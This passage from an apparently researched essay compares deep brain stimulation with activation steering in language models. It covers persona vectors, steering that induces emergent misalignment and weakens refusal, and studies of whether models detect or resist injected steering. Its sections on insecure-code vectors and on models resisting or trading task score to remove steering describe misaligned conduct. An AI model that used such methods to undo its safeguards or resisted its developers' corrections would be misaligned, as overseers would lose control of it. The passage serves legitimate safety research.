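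The method starts with a plain-language description of the trait and a guide for scoring it. From these, the researcher writes some instructions telling the model to show the trait and others telling it to do the opposite, then has the model answer the same questions under both. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) used 20 questions and five phrasings of the instructions. In one example, the question is what to do with a neighbour's lost wallet full of cash, and the "evil" answer is to keep the money and return the empty wallet.

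A second model scores each answer from 0 to 100 for the trait and for coherence, and the researcher discards answers that are incoherent or ignore the instruction. As with other steering vectors, the researcher then averages the residual stream over each remaining answer and subtracts the average for answers without the trait from the average for answers with it.

The researcher needs the instructions only to build the vector, and can later add it while the model answers ordinary questions that do not mention the trait.

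Moskvoretskii and colleagues repeated the procedure at 17 stages in the training of OLMo-3-7B. They could build working vectors after only 0.22 percent of pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns to predict text. These early vectors had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the final ones (an angle of roughly 73 degrees), but they could still steer the finished assistant. The vector for evil reached nearly its full effect early on, while the one for humour had barely emerged by the end of pretraining. Later training on pairs of better and worse answers weakened the effect of the evil and sycophancy vectors without removing it. A polite assistant therefore still has a direction for evil that steering can use, much as Golden Gate Claude already had one for the bridge.

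### Uses of persona vectors and their costs

The simplest use of a trait's vector is to monitor the trait by measuring how much of the residual stream lies along the vector. This doesn't reduce the model's abilities because it doesn't change the activations. *Behavioral Assurance for Socially Deployed AI Agents* (2026) describes a related direction, the "Assistant Axis", which tracks how far a model has drifted from its usual assistant character. Drift along this axis sometimes coincides with undesirable behaviour.

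The same measurement can help predict how fine-tuning will change a model. The researcher gives the original and fine-tuned models the same prompts, subtracts the original model's average activations from the fine-tuned model's, and checks how much of the difference lies along the persona vector. Suppose the vector is (0.6, 0.8), the original model's average is (2, 1) and the fine-tuned model's is (2.5, 2). The part along the vector has risen from 2 to 3.1, so the researcher would expect the fine-tuned model to show more of the trait. Chen, Arditi and colleagues found that models with larger shifts along the vector tended to express the trait more strongly. A researcher can also screen data before training by comparing the model's activations for the answers in the data with its activations for its own answers to the same questions.

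Such checks are useful because fine-tuning can alter traits unrelated to the task. According to *Objective Matters* (2026), ordinary fine-tuning made models more likely to give Machiavellian, narcissistic or psychopathic answers to personality questions. Two other training methods, one of which penalises the model for moving away from its original outputs, produced almost no such change.

Like any steering vector, a persona vector can also strengthen or weaken a trait while the model runs. Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, tested subtracting these vectors in Llama-3.1-8B and in Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 14 billion parameters. Trait scores fell below 6 percent, and coherence stayed above 89 percent except for the hallucination trait in Llama, where it fell to 40 percent at the highest strength.

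A developer can also restrain a trait by adding its vector during fine-tuning, which is known as preventative steering. If the training data contain a lot of flattery, training would normally change the model's weights until the model flatters too. When the sycophancy vector already makes the model flatter people, training needs to change the weights less in that direction. The developer then removes the vector, and the finished model should flatter less than it would have otherwise. In follow-up experiments, Chen and Arditi recommended this method because it lowers scores less on MMLU, a test covering 57 academic subjects.

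Tang and colleagues confirmed that preventative steering does little harm to a model's knowledge. MMLU scores varied by no more than 2.1 percentage points as the steering strength increased, and coherence held steady. But the method only partly worked. Fine-tuning on data full of each trait had raised the trait scores to between 89 and 100 percent. With preventative steering at the highest strength, sycophancy fell to 28 percent in Llama but only to 76 percent in the larger Qwen model, and hallucination never fell below 70 percent.

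Good scores on a knowledge test don't always mean that steering is harmless. *PERSONA* (2026) reports that a method for adjusting personality kept or slightly improved MMLU scores. However, the method adjusts its strength for each question and had set it close to zero on that test, so the scores are weak evidence about the harm stronger steering might do.

### A side effect on refusal

Tang and colleagues also measured a disposition they had not targeted, the models' willingness to refuse harmful requests. Preventative steering with the hallucination vector changed this more than it changed hallucination. Without steering, the fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter Qwen model complied with 72.3 percent of the harmful requests in the HarmBench set. At the highest steering strength, it complied with 4.4 percent, though its hallucination score was still 77 percent. Compliance fell from 61 to 22 percent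 in Llama and from 91.2 to 6.3 percent in the larger Qwen model.

The steering may have done this by preventing damage from the training data. Models fine-tuned on the hallucination data complied with far more harmful requests than models fine-tuned on the sycophancy data, so the hallucination data seem to have weakened refusal on their own. Sycophancy steering had smaller effects that varied by test. In the larger Qwen model, compliance with unsafe requests rose from 42 to 59 percent on one test, while the harmfulness score fell from 67 to 61 percent on another. Each figure comes from a single training run, so small differences may be noise, but noise is less likely to explain the drop from 72.3 to 4.4 percent. The MMLU scores would not have shown any of these shifts.

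Traits can also interfere with each other when researchers combine their vectors. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) found that two vectors undermined each other only when steering could readily move both traits. Traits the model already showed by default held steady. The paper argues that a model's traits are better pictured as a map than as a set of sliders, and the asymmetry that Sun and Zhang found in their altruism vector supports this.

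### From insecure code to harmful answers

The clearest evidence that a narrow change can spread through a model first came from fine-tuning. Betley and colleagues reported in 2025 that models trained to write insecure code when users hadn't asked for it also gave disturbing answers to open-ended questions about power, harm and society, an effect called emergent misalignment. One proposed explanation is that training on bad code strengthens the whole character of someone who would write it, and the model then answers every question as that character.

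Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, tested whether steering can have a similar effect without any change to the model's weights. They fine-tuned a model on insecure code, measured how its activations had shifted, and used the average shift to steer the original model. They did this with six models and tested each on two sets of harmful requests, StrongREJECT and HEx-PHI. Another model judged the answers, and an answer counted only if it was harmful and coherent. The table gives the percentage of requests that received such an answer.

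| Model | StrongREJECT: original | Fine-tuned | Steered | HEx-PHI: original | Fine-tuned | Steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.0 | 11.5 | 18.2 | 0.3 | 21.7 | 27.0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.3 | 13.4 | 19.8 | 0.0 | 26.3 | 39.7 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.0 | 19.8 | 23.3 | 0.0 | 28.7 | 35.3 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 1.6 | 21.7 | 57.5 | 4.3 | 32.7 | 62.0 |
| Gemma3-12B | 2.9 | 1.9 | 11.2 | 2.7 | 6.7 | 15.3 |
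| Llama3.1-8B | 2.2 | 0.6 | 20.5 | 4.3 | 8.0 | 34.0 |

Steering produced more harmful answers than fine-tuning in every model. In Qwen3.5-27B, the model that Cao and colleagues studied most closely, the rate of harmful answers rose in all 16 categories of request, including malware, disinformation and financial advice. Vectors built from bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports also raised the rate. The fine-tuned models often brought programming into answers where it did not belong, but the steered models did this less often. The vector therefore seems to represent something more general than a tendency to write bad code.

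The effect depends on the vector's content, since vectors built in the same way from secure code did not have a comparable effect. This control is important because, as Cao and colleagues note, earlier researchers had found that even random vectors can weaken refusal. The effect also depends on the steering strength. Cao and colleagues chose that strength, so it is less surprising that steering did more harm than the fine-tuning it came from. In a separate test on Qwen3.5-27B, the rate peaked at 37 percent at a moderate strength. It was zero at the highest strength, but only because almost every answer was incoherent.

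The harmful answers cover many subjects, but a change in one disposition could explain them all. Every request in the two sets asks for something harmful, so a model that just stopped refusing would fail in all 16 categories without having become malicious. The models in the original research on emergent misalignment could often still refuse direct requests for harm but gave worrying answers to open-ended questions, which is closer to a change of character. Cao and colleagues cite an experiment by Dunefsky and Cohan in which vectors for writing vulnerable code also produced harmful answers to open-ended prompts. A stronger test would check whether a steered model that complies with harmful requests also lies, seeks power or shows contempt for people when nobody has asked it to do anything wrong.

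### How far the changes spread

On the present evidence, steering can have wider effects beyond its target than stimulation does in ordinary treatment. After a year, the Oslo patients had changed significantly on one of seven broad traits, and far more of the Cleveland patients gained valued characteristics than lost them. In the models, a vector made from insecure code led to harmful answers on many other subjects, and a vector for hallucination affected refusal more than hallucination.

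This comparison is somewhat biased against steering. Clinicians adjust the settings when they see unwanted effects, as they did for the three apathetic patients. Group studies therefore describe patients whose clinicians have already tried to prevent changes of character, and may underestimate how much stimulation could change character without those adjustments. Cao and colleagues, however, chose a vector and strength to produce a harmful effect. A closer comparison would use a model whose developer had adjusted the steering strength to get one useful change with as few side effects as possible.

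The changes may also spread for different reasons. Current meant for the movement region of the subthalamic nucleus can reach neighbouring regions, so which traits change depends partly on the anatomy within a few millimetres of the electrode. In a model, the spread seems to depend more on which traits appear together in the training text. People who knowingly supply dangerous code may resemble people who give other kinds of harmful help, so steering a model towards the first behaviour could also produce the second. If this is right, studying the training text might help a developer guess which traits will change together, while a surgeon would need a map of the patient's brain to do the same.

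The model experiments are better at establishing causes. Researchers can compare the same model with and without a vector on hundreds of identical requests, and Cao and colleagues found the effect in six models. Most of the patient studies have no comparison group and can't separate the effects of the current from those of the medication or the disease. But the patient studies cover months of ordinary life, and the ratings come partly from people who had known the patient for decades. In the model experiments, the ratings usually come from another model and are based on short answers to artificial questions. These experiments show that a local intervention can change dispositions nobody meant to change, but they provide little evidence about whether a steered model would keep its new character through weeks of varied work.

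## Whether the patient or the model notices, resists or accepts the change

Asking patients whether they accept a change in their character may not be a reliable way to judge it, because the treatment that caused the change may also have affected their answer. In one extreme case, stimulation allowed a 62-year-old Dutch man with Parkinson's disease to move but left him unable to make sound decisions. He could make them when the stimulation was off, but then he could not leave his bed.

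### A nursing home or a psychiatric ward

*Manipulation of mental competence* (Leentjens, Visser-Vandewalle and colleagues, 2004), a case report in Dutch, describes a man with Parkinson's disease who was admitted to hospital three years after he began stimulation of the subthalamic nucleus. The stimulation had made him manic. He behaved chaotically, had delusions of grandeur and ran up serious debts, and a mood stabiliser did not help. His doctors considered him mentally incompetent, unable to make valid decisions about his own treatment. When they adjusted the stimulation, his insight and judgement returned, but his Parkinson's symptoms became so severe that he was bedridden.

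No stimulation setting gave the patient both mobility and sound judgement. The usable range had shrunk as his disease progressed, according to Leentjens, Horstkötter and de Wert (2017) in *Ethische overwegingen bij de behandeling van psychiatrische aandoeningen met diepe hersenstimulatie*. He could live either in a nursing home, with a clear mind but a severe disability, or on a long-stay psychiatric ward, manic but able to move about and manage everyday tasks.

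The doctors asked him to choose while the stimulation was off, because they considered him competent only in that state. He chose stimulation and the psychiatric ward, and was then legally committed to a regional hospital, as he wished.

He seems to have found immobility worse than mania. Glannon (2009), in *Stimulating brains, altering minds*, calls the choice the lesser of two evils and treats the mania as a side effect that the man accepted so that he could move again. If so, he endorsed the treatment as a whole, but he need not have endorsed the wants that came with it or thought that his manic spending reflected anything he cared about.

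### Which state speaks for the patient

Glannon treats the case as a question of autonomy, the capacity to make informed decisions for oneself. The man had this capacity when unstimulated, so his decision counts, even though it took the capacity away. Glannon finds this paradoxical and compares it to an advance directive, in which a competent person tells doctors how to treat them once they can no longer decide. But dementia usually removes competence gradually and permanently, whereas the stimulator would remove this man's competence at once, and his doctors could restore it by switching the device off. Glannon concludes that they must offer to do so later and ask him again. If he refuses this offer while competent, they must respect his refusal.

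Glannon rejects the possible objection that despair at being bedridden had distorted the man's judgement. He argues that the man showed no obvious emotional impairment, and that even a mildly depressed person can understand what a treatment will do.

Kraemer (2013), in *Authenticity or autonomy?*, sees a conflict between autonomy and authenticity in the same case. Kraemer (2011), in *Me, Myself and My Brain Implant*, had defined authenticity as a felt state, which a patient might express by saying "I feel like myself", and alienation as its opposite. Some patients feel like themselves only under stimulation, and others only without it. Kraemer suggests that the Dutch patient may have chosen stimulation because he felt authentic with it and alienated without it. If so, the doctors let him decide while he felt alienated, and he was legally incompetent in the state that felt authentic to him.

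The two readings lead to the same outcome here because the man chose stimulation while competent. They would conflict if he had chosen the nursing home while unstimulated and then, whenever the device was on, insisted that he felt like himself only with it on. Glannon's argument would favour the decision he made while competent. Kraemer's concern would be a reason to give his protest some weight, although Kraemer offers no rule for settling such cases.

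Richter (2026), in *The foundational role of autonomy for brain-computer interfaces*, objects that Kraemer's reading is speculative without the patient's testimony about feeling authentic. Glannon's account of the patient's motives is also an inference, but the argument from competence depends only on the facts that he was competent and that he chose. Even testimony he gave under stimulation would be hard to interpret, because mania often brings great confidence, and a strong sense of being oneself could be part of the mania. Kraemer points out that feeling authentic is different from feeling good, but the current could produce either.

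### Endorsement as a test

Leentjens, Horstkötter and de Wert argue that a change in a patient's values, habits and self-understanding should be judged by whether the patient finds it disruptive or liberating. They don't consider such a change a problem in itself, since a divorce or the death of a spouse can have the same effect. Pugh, Pycroft and colleagues describe interviews by de Haan and colleagues with people treated for obsessive-compulsive disorder. Some felt that stimulation had made them more themselves, while others reported specific changes that felt alien.

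Relatives may also disagree with the patient. *Current Neuroethical Perspectives on Deep Brain Stimulation and Neuromodulation for Neuropsychiatric Disorders* (Shaw, Pyreddy and colleagues, 2025) reviews 77 publications, including a commentary on a woman with severe Tourette syndrome who preferred her more "normal" self after treatment, while her family worried that her political and religious views had changed. The stimulation can't have altered the family's judgement, but relatives sometimes miss familiar traits that the patient is glad to lose.

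Asking a patient only once whether they endorse a change is a weak test of its authenticity, because stimulation could change both a trait and the patient's opinion of it. A patient who became reckless under stimulation might also come to admire recklessness, and so approve of the change. Pugh, Maslen and Savulescu (2017), in *Deep Brain Stimulation, Authenticity and Value*, therefore judge authenticity by a person's values over time, and assess whether a trait is authentic separately from whether a value is. A shy patient who had always wanted to be more sociable could count a new ease with strangers as their own, even though it began with stimulation. This is harder to say of Mr. B.'s love of Johnny Cash, because music had never mattered much to him before. One could have asked him, with the stimulators off, whether he minded becoming a devoted fan again when they were turned back on.

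Meier and D'Sa (2025), in *On/Off-Discrepancies in medical decision-making*, propose that when a patient with a stimulator has to decide about some other treatment, doctors should routinely offer to ask once with the device on and once with it off. In their invented example, a woman with bowel cancer declines a demanding operation while her stimulator is lowering her mood, but feels able to face it when the device is off. She understands her options equally well both times.

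If the patient's answers in the two states differ, Meier and D'Sa see five ways to proceed. The doctor can follow the answer from the patient's usual state, the latest answer or the earliest one. The doctor can also show the patient the reasons they gave in the other state and ask them to reconsider, or change the treatments on offer until the patient makes the same choice in both states. Meier and D'Sa do not recommend one option for every case, because the choice depends on what one takes a person's authentic self to be.

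Even showing patients their earlier reasons, which sounds like the fairest method, doesn't let them judge from a neutral position, because they are always either stimulated or not when they compare the two sets. The effects of stimulation can also take hours to wear off, and patients remember the first conversation during the second. For people treated for psychiatric disorders, switching off the stimulation may bring back extreme distress.

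Patients cannot be relied on to notice how stimulation influences them. Meier and D'Sa explain that people often fit the effects of stimulation into a coherent story about their own reasons. Consistent with this, patients in a card game run by Patel and colleagues bet less under a current that they could not feel.

### Whether a model can tell that it is being steered

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026, first released by Anthropic in 2025), Lindsey tested whether Claude models notice steering. Lindsey told a model that researchers might inject "thoughts" into its activations, then asked whether it detected one. Lindsey added a vector for a concept in some trials and nothing in others. For example, when the vector was for text in capital letters, Claude Opus 4.1 reported an injected thought that seemed related to loudness or shouting.

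The model reported an unexpected thought before it had written anything about shouting. The timing matters because a model that has already produced several odd sentences could infer from them that something was wrong, as an outside reader could. The wording of the question matters too. If Lindsey had asked what the model was thinking about, a vector for "love" might simply have made it answer "love". To say that it notices an unexpected thought, the model has to register something about its own state.

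Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20 percent of the time at the best layer and strength. The versions of Claude that Anthropic had released almost never raised false alarms. A report of steering from these models is therefore strong evidence, but the lack of a report is not strong evidence that the model wasn't steered. For example, if researchers steer a model in 50 of 100 trials, and it misses 80 percent of the injections and never raises a false alarm, it will report nothing in 40 steered trials and 50 unsteered ones. This means it was steered in 44 percent of the trials where it reported nothing. Lindsey also warns that the models may invent details, such as that the thought was "overly intense".

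The low detection rate may partly reflect a reluctance to answer "yes". *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) traces how an injected concept leads to a report. Features in the layers just after the injection respond to the concept and suppress later features that would otherwise produce the answer "No". Removing the directions involved in refusal substantially improved detection. Lindsey also found that some older Claude models did better in versions trained not to refuse. According to *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, the results are hard to reconcile with the simpler idea that steering just makes a model more likely to say yes.

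### Detection without resistance

Training can make detection far more reliable. In *Steering Awareness*, Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025) fine-tuned seven models to report and name injected concepts. They trained the models on 500 concepts, along with trials that used a random vector or no vector, and tested them on 121 new concepts. Before training, the models detected between 0 and 8.1 percent of the injections. After training, the best model, Qwen2.5-32B, detected 95.5 percent and named the right concept in 71.2 percent of the trials. None of the seven trained models reported an injection on unsteered inputs.

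Fonseca Rivera and Africa give a formula for how detectable a steering vector v should be at strength α:

α√(vᵀΣ⁻¹v)

Here Σ describes how much the activations normally vary in each direction from one prompt to another. A push is easier to detect if it is strong, or if it goes in a direction where the activations usually vary little. For example, with a vector of length one and a strength of 2, the formula gives 2 if the activations along that vector normally have a standard deviation of 1. It gives 0.5 if the standard deviation is 4, because a push of the same size is then much harder to tell from ordinary variation. In Gemma-2-9B, detection was near zero below a strength of 1 and above 90 percent at a strength of 2.

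The trained models almost never detected vectors that researchers had calculated by other methods if those vectors pointed in a very different direction from the training vectors. A developer who trains a model this way therefore cannot assume that it will detect an unfamiliar kind of steering.

The researchers then tested whether detecting steering helped a model resist it. They built vectors that pushed models towards a particular wrong answer to each of 150 factual questions. The table shows how often each model detected steering, and how often steering produced the intended wrong answer, averaged over six steering strengths.

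| Model | Detection before training (%) | Detection after (%) | Wrong answers before (%) | Wrong answers after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.0 | 90.8 | 14.1 | 39.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 7.9 | 95.5 | 21.2 | 34.8 |
| DeepSeek-7B | 0.0 | 50.0 | 33.0 | 45.6 |
| Llama-3-8B | 8.1 | 43.3 | 33.0 | 42.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.6 | 85.5 | 24.2 | 28.6 |

Steering succeeded more often after training in all five models. This doesn't mean that noticing steering makes a model give in to it, because Qwen2.5-7B became almost as good at detection as Gemma but had the smallest rise in wrong answers. Part of the rise occurred because strong steering often made the original models incoherent, and an incoherent answer did not count as the intended wrong one. At the highest strength, 55 percent of the original Qwen2.5-32B's answers were incoherent. The trained models stayed fluent and gave the wrong answer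 clearly.

The fine-tuning also made the model refuse fewer harmful requests, even without steering. The trained Qwen2.5-32B complied with 23 percent of a set of such requests, compared with 1 percent for the original. Adding a vector for compliance widened the gap from about 22 percentage points to between 32 and 36, so the trained model's greater response to the vector accounts for at most 14 points.

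Measurements inside Gemma suggest why detection did not help. Vectors for different concepts start out pointing in different directions, but the later layers gradually turn their effects towards one shared direction, which leads the model to report steering. Fonseca Rivera and Africa suggest that this signal produces the report but does not feed back to cancel the steering, so the model can correctly say that it is being steered while the steering still works.

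### Returning to the question

Some models recover from steering without being trained to detect it. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked five models to explain everyday subjects, such as how to calculate a probability, while steering them towards an unrelated topic. When they steered Llama-3.3-70B towards body positions, one of its answers began by discussing standing, sitting and lying down. With the steering still on, the model then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and explained probability fairly well, apart from a stray reference to a law of optics.

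McKenzie and colleagues had another model divide each answer into attempts and score them. They counted a recovery only if the steered model openly started again and its last attempt scored higher than its first. Llama-3.3-70B recovered in 3.8 percent of nearly 4,900 steered answers. It started again in 7.4 percent, so about half of its restarts helped. Gemma-2-27B, Gemma-2-9B, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B each recovered in fewer than 1 percent. The researchers saw no restarts in 7,892 unsteered trials. Only one large model recovered at a substantial rate, so its training or architecture, rather than its size, may explain the difference. The count also leaves out answers in which a model returned to the subject without saying so.

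In these recoveries, the model mostly notices the problem by reading what it has written, and relies less on an inner sense of being steered than the word "resistance" suggests. When McKenzie and colleagues gave an unsteered Llama-3.3-70B the beginning of an off-topic answer, it corrected itself in 7 to 13.5 percent of cases, and about 95 percent of those corrections succeeded. The steered model, given a similar opening, corrected itself in only 2 to 3 percent of cases, and about half of those corrections succeeded. Steering therefore makes the model worse at both noticing the problem and recovering from it.

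Reading its own text does not fully explain how the model stays on the subject after a restart. The researchers compared its answers after natural restarts with its continuations of an on-topic passage of the same length, under the same steering. The model improved 2.1 times as much after natural restarts. The researchers also found 26 features associated with self-correction. Switching these off reduced the recovery rate from 3.8 to 2.8 percent, while switching off random features did not reduce restarts.

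Adding one instruction to stop and get back on track after going off-topic raised recovery from 3.8 to 14.8 percent. Training Llama-3.1-8B on examples of self-correction made it start again more often but no more successfully. Like the models trained to detect steering, it learned to say the right thing but gained little ability to act on it.

A model that returns to a question about probability is resuming its task, and may not recover its values in the same way. Cao and colleagues' insecure-code vector still produced harmful answers, despite any tendency of the model to recover. Resistance would not always be desirable either because, as McKenzie and colleagues point out, a model cannot tell malicious steering from steering that a developer uses to make it safer.

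### Asking an unsteered copy

With a model, researchers can avoid several of the problems that Meier and D'Sa describe. They can ask a steered and an unsteered copy the same question at the same time, whereas a doctor cannot consult a patient's unstimulated self while the stimulator is on. The researchers don't have to wait for the effects of steering to wear off, and neither copy remembers the other's conversation. They can also give each copy the other's reasons and let both reconsider.

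The unsteered copy is not a neutral judge, though, because training gave it the dispositions it judges by. If a developer were steering a model to make it less sycophantic, the unsteered copy would still be sycophantic and might be the wrong one to ask. It also has less information than the Dutch patient, who had lived with stimulation for three years and could remember what it was like. The copy has only a description or a transcript of how the steered model behaves.

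The steered copy's approval has the opposite weakness, because the steering may have produced it. Lindsey showed something similar by planting an out-of-place word, "bread", in a model's answer. When asked about the word, the model called it an accident. But when Lindsey added a vector for bread to the activations from just before the planted word, the model said it had intended the word. Lindsey takes this as evidence that the model uses its earlier activations to judge whether it meant what it said. It also means that someone who can change those activations can make a model claim a choice it did not make.

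Claiming one word is very different from approving of a new character. To test approval directly, researchers could steer one copy of a model towards generosity, another towards selfishness and a third in a random direction, then ask all three and an unsteered copy whether they would rather be generous or selfish. If the first two copies each preferred the character they were steered towards, their approval would show only that the steering worked. If the copy steered towards selfishness still preferred to be generous, some of what it cared about before would seem to have survived.

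Because self-reports and behaviour can change independently under steering, the copies should also have a way to act on their answers. For instance, a model could give up part of its task score to have the steering removed. The Dutch patient made a similar trade when he accepted committal to a psychiatric ward to keep the stimulation.

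## Loss of ability as the strength of the intervention rises

One Dutch patient could move only at stimulation settings that took away his judgement. Few patients lose this much, and at ordinary strengths both stimulation and steering leave most abilities intact. However, patients can name fewer words in a minute after surgery, and models write worse under strong steering. Broad tests of ability can miss either problem.

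### Fewer words in a minute

Verbal fluency is the ability that declines most consistently after surgery on the subthalamic nucleus. In a verbal fluency test, a patient has one minute to name as many words as possible that start with a given letter (phonemic fluency) or belong to a category such as animals (semantic fluency). Ning, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *Neuropsychological outcomes comparing deep brain stimulation and best medical treatment*, pooled ten randomised studies with 1,274 patients, most of whom either had electrodes in that nucleus or were in the comparison group. Relative to patients on medication alone, the stimulated patients' scores fell by 3.0 points on phonemic fluency and 2.2 on semantic fluency.

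They also did worse on the hardest part of the Stroop test, which measures executive function (the control of attention and action) by having a person name the colour of the ink while ignoring a word that spells a different colour. The difference was 3.1 points, but it could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2 to 6.0. They did not do significantly worse at just reading the words or naming the colours. Their scores also did not differ significantly on a general dementia scale or on a card-sorting test, which measures how well people adapt when a rule changes.

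Six of the ten studies had a high risk of bias in at least one respect, often because the testers knew who had had surgery or because many patients dropped out. Too few of the ten reported memory scores in a form that Ning and colleagues could combine. Bucur and Papagno (2022), in *Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson Disease*, cover memory in 48 studies, most of them not randomised, with results one to three years after surgery. Phonemic fluency fell by 0.42 standard deviations, and performance on the Stroop test by 0.30. Immediate recall and working memory did not change significantly. Delayed recall fell by only 0.13 standard deviations after surgery. The difference from patients on drugs alone was 0.40, but that figure comes from five studies, two of which influenced it disproportionately.

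*Declining verbal fluency after DBS in Parkinson's disease* (Pennings, Verwijk and colleagues, 2026) compared the words 94 patients produced on verbal fluency tests before surgery and six months after it. People tend to list related words together, such as "snail" and "snow", and then jump to a new group. The patients' total fell from 38.4 words to 36.1, and the number of jumps fell from 29.7 to 26.6, but the groups stayed about the same size. This suggests that the patients still had access to their vocabulary but moved less readily from one part of it to another. Pennings and colleagues could not explain the decline by slower thinking or poorer executive function, and suggest that slower speech may contribute.

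Patients also varied widely around the average. Fluency declined reliably in 23 of the 94 and improved reliably in 11. With the researchers' cut-off, measurement error alone would put about five patients in each group.

### Damage from surgery and effects of the current

The surgeon reaches the nucleus by pushing an electrode through healthy brain tissue, which could itself cause a loss of fluency. Tröster, Jankovic and colleagues (2016), in *Neuropsychological outcomes from constant current deep brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease*, separated the effect of the surgery from that of the current. They implanted electrodes in 136 patients and randomly chose 35 to wait three months before stimulation began, while the other 101 waited a week. The table gives the average fluency scores, on a scale where the general population averages 10 with a standard deviation of 3.

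| Test | Current on: before surgery | Current on: three months later | Current off: before surgery | Current off: three months later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words by letter | 10.6 | 9.1 | 10.5 | 9.6 |
| Words by category | 10.6 | 8.7 | 10.2 | 8.8 |
| Switching between categories | 10.4 | 9.2 | 11.4 | 9.5 |

Patients who had received no current lost nearly as much fluency as those who had, and they lost more on the switching test. None of the differences between the groups was significant, so most of the early loss probably comes from the operation. Tröster and colleagues think that the current adds to the loss, because the declines in letter fluency and on the Stroop test were significant only in the stimulated group. This is weak evidence, since that group was almost three times as large and a decline of the same size would reach significance more easily. On the colour-word part of the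 Stroop test, for instance, the stimulated patients lost 2.9 points and the unstimulated patients lost 2.4, but only the stimulated group's decline was significant.

Comparisons of the same patients with the current on and off also suggest that surgery, rather than stimulation, causes the decline in verbal fluency. Atkinson-Clement, Leimbach and Jahanshahi (2019), in *Subthalamic Nucleus Stimulation Does Not Have Any Acute Effects on Verbal Fluency*, tested 31 patients both ways and found no difference in how many words they produced or how quickly their output slowed over the minute. Most earlier comparisons agree, although three found that the current made fluency worse. Vonberg, Ehlen and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Brain Stimulation of the Subthalamic Nucleus Improves Lexical Switching*, found that 11 patients moved between groups of words more often with the current on. The timing of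 the decline also points to surgery. According to *Apathy and Reduced Speed of Processing Underlie Decline in Verbal Fluency*, it can appear within a month and then changes little. However, Atkinson-Clement and colleagues left the current off for only half an hour, which may be too short to undo the effects of months of stimulation.

Steering has no equivalent of this surgical harm. When a researcher stops adding the vector, the model computes exactly as it did before. When a patient's stimulator is turned off, the electrode and any damage from inserting it remain.

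### Higher amplitude and neighbouring tissue

The current itself may cause little loss of ability at a well-chosen setting, but higher amplitudes bring new effects. The electric field weakens with distance from the contact, so the pulses trigger only fibres close enough to it. As a rough rule, the amplitude needed to trigger a fibre grows with the square of its distance. Doubling the amplitude therefore extends the reach by about 41 percent and nearly triples the volume of affected tissue, since 1.41 cubed is about 2.8.

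The subthalamic nucleus is only several millimetres across, so a stronger current soon spreads to other structures. The internal capsule, a thick bundle of fibres that carries commands from the cortex to the muscles, runs beside it. Current that reaches these fibres can make the face or hand contract and slur the patient's speech. Current that spreads within the nucleus to the region involved in emotion can cause hypomania. A clinician who raises the amplitude to further relieve stiffness may therefore also cause these other effects.

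Some loss of fluency may also come from this spread. Pennings and colleagues cite a study that linked improved movement to the rear and outer parts of the nucleus and the effect on fluency to the rear and inner parts. Ordinary electrodes are large enough to stimulate both at once. Another study they cite found the largest declines in fluency in patients stimulated relatively high in the left nucleus. If that is right, moving the current upwards, which relieved three patients of severe apathy, could reduce fluency in others.

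Newer electrodes have segmented contacts, so a clinician can aim the current to one side. In *Antero‐Lateral Subthalamic Nucleus Theta Stimulation Improves Verbal Fluency in Parkinson's Disease*, Schoenwald, Bahners and colleagues (2025) tried three directions in each of 20 patients, at only six pulses a second. Neither the patients nor the testers knew which setting was on. Patients produced more words with the best direction than with no current or with current spreading in all directions.

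The researchers chose the best direction for each patient after seeing the scores, which they acknowledge inflates the effect. Even if the three directions were equally good, the best of three noisy scores would average about 0.85 standard deviations above their true level. In a map of the current, the helpful spot appeared to lie towards the front and outer side of the nucleus, but this was not statistically significant (P = 0.311). The researchers also did not measure whether these settings relieved the patients' movement symptoms.

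### Correct answers and incoherent text

Increasing the strength of steering only scales the same vector, so it has no equivalent of brain stimulation spreading into neighbouring tissue. But a higher strength also moves the residual stream further from the values the later layers were trained to handle, and eventually the output becomes incoherent. In the experiment by Cao and colleagues on insecure code, all 313 of the model's answers were coherent at a strength of 1, and only one was harmful. At a strength of 3, 63 answers were coherent, and at 5 only four were.

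Knowledge tests often show little of this damage. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) tested six models on the multiple-choice test MMLU and on a set of trivia questions. The largest change was usually below 5 percentage points, although one model's MMLU score changed by 12.3 points. Another model scored 22 percent on MMLU without steering, below the 25 percent expected from guessing, so its stable score is not evidence of how steering affects knowledge.

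*Steering at the Source* (2026) shows that a stable score can be misleading. Steering two models towards various personas lowered their MMLU scores by no more than 0.5 percent, except for the hallucination persona, even at strengths where their written answers were already incoherent. Scores on an instruction-following test declined only modestly, and coherence collapsed at lower strengths than those scores would suggest. A likely reason is that MMLU's multiple-choice questions need only a one-letter answer, whereas small errors can build up over the hundreds of tokens in a paragraph, since each token depends on earlier ones also written under steering.

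When a steered model has to write out its answers, the less coherent ones also tend to be less accurate. *Mind the Performance Gap* (2026) steered two Llama models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, using features like the one behind Golden Gate Claude. The least coherent answers were correct 30 to 35 percent of the time, and the most coherent 70 to 90 percent. The correlation between coherence and accuracy was moderate, at about 0.3, and many fluent answers were wrong. An earlier overview, *A Sober Look at Steering Vectors for LLMs* (Braun, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2024), cites an experiment in which steering in some cases damaged answers to complex questions as much as halving the computing power used in pretraining. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) found that scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, also inevitably fell as an "evil" vector was made stronger and stronger.

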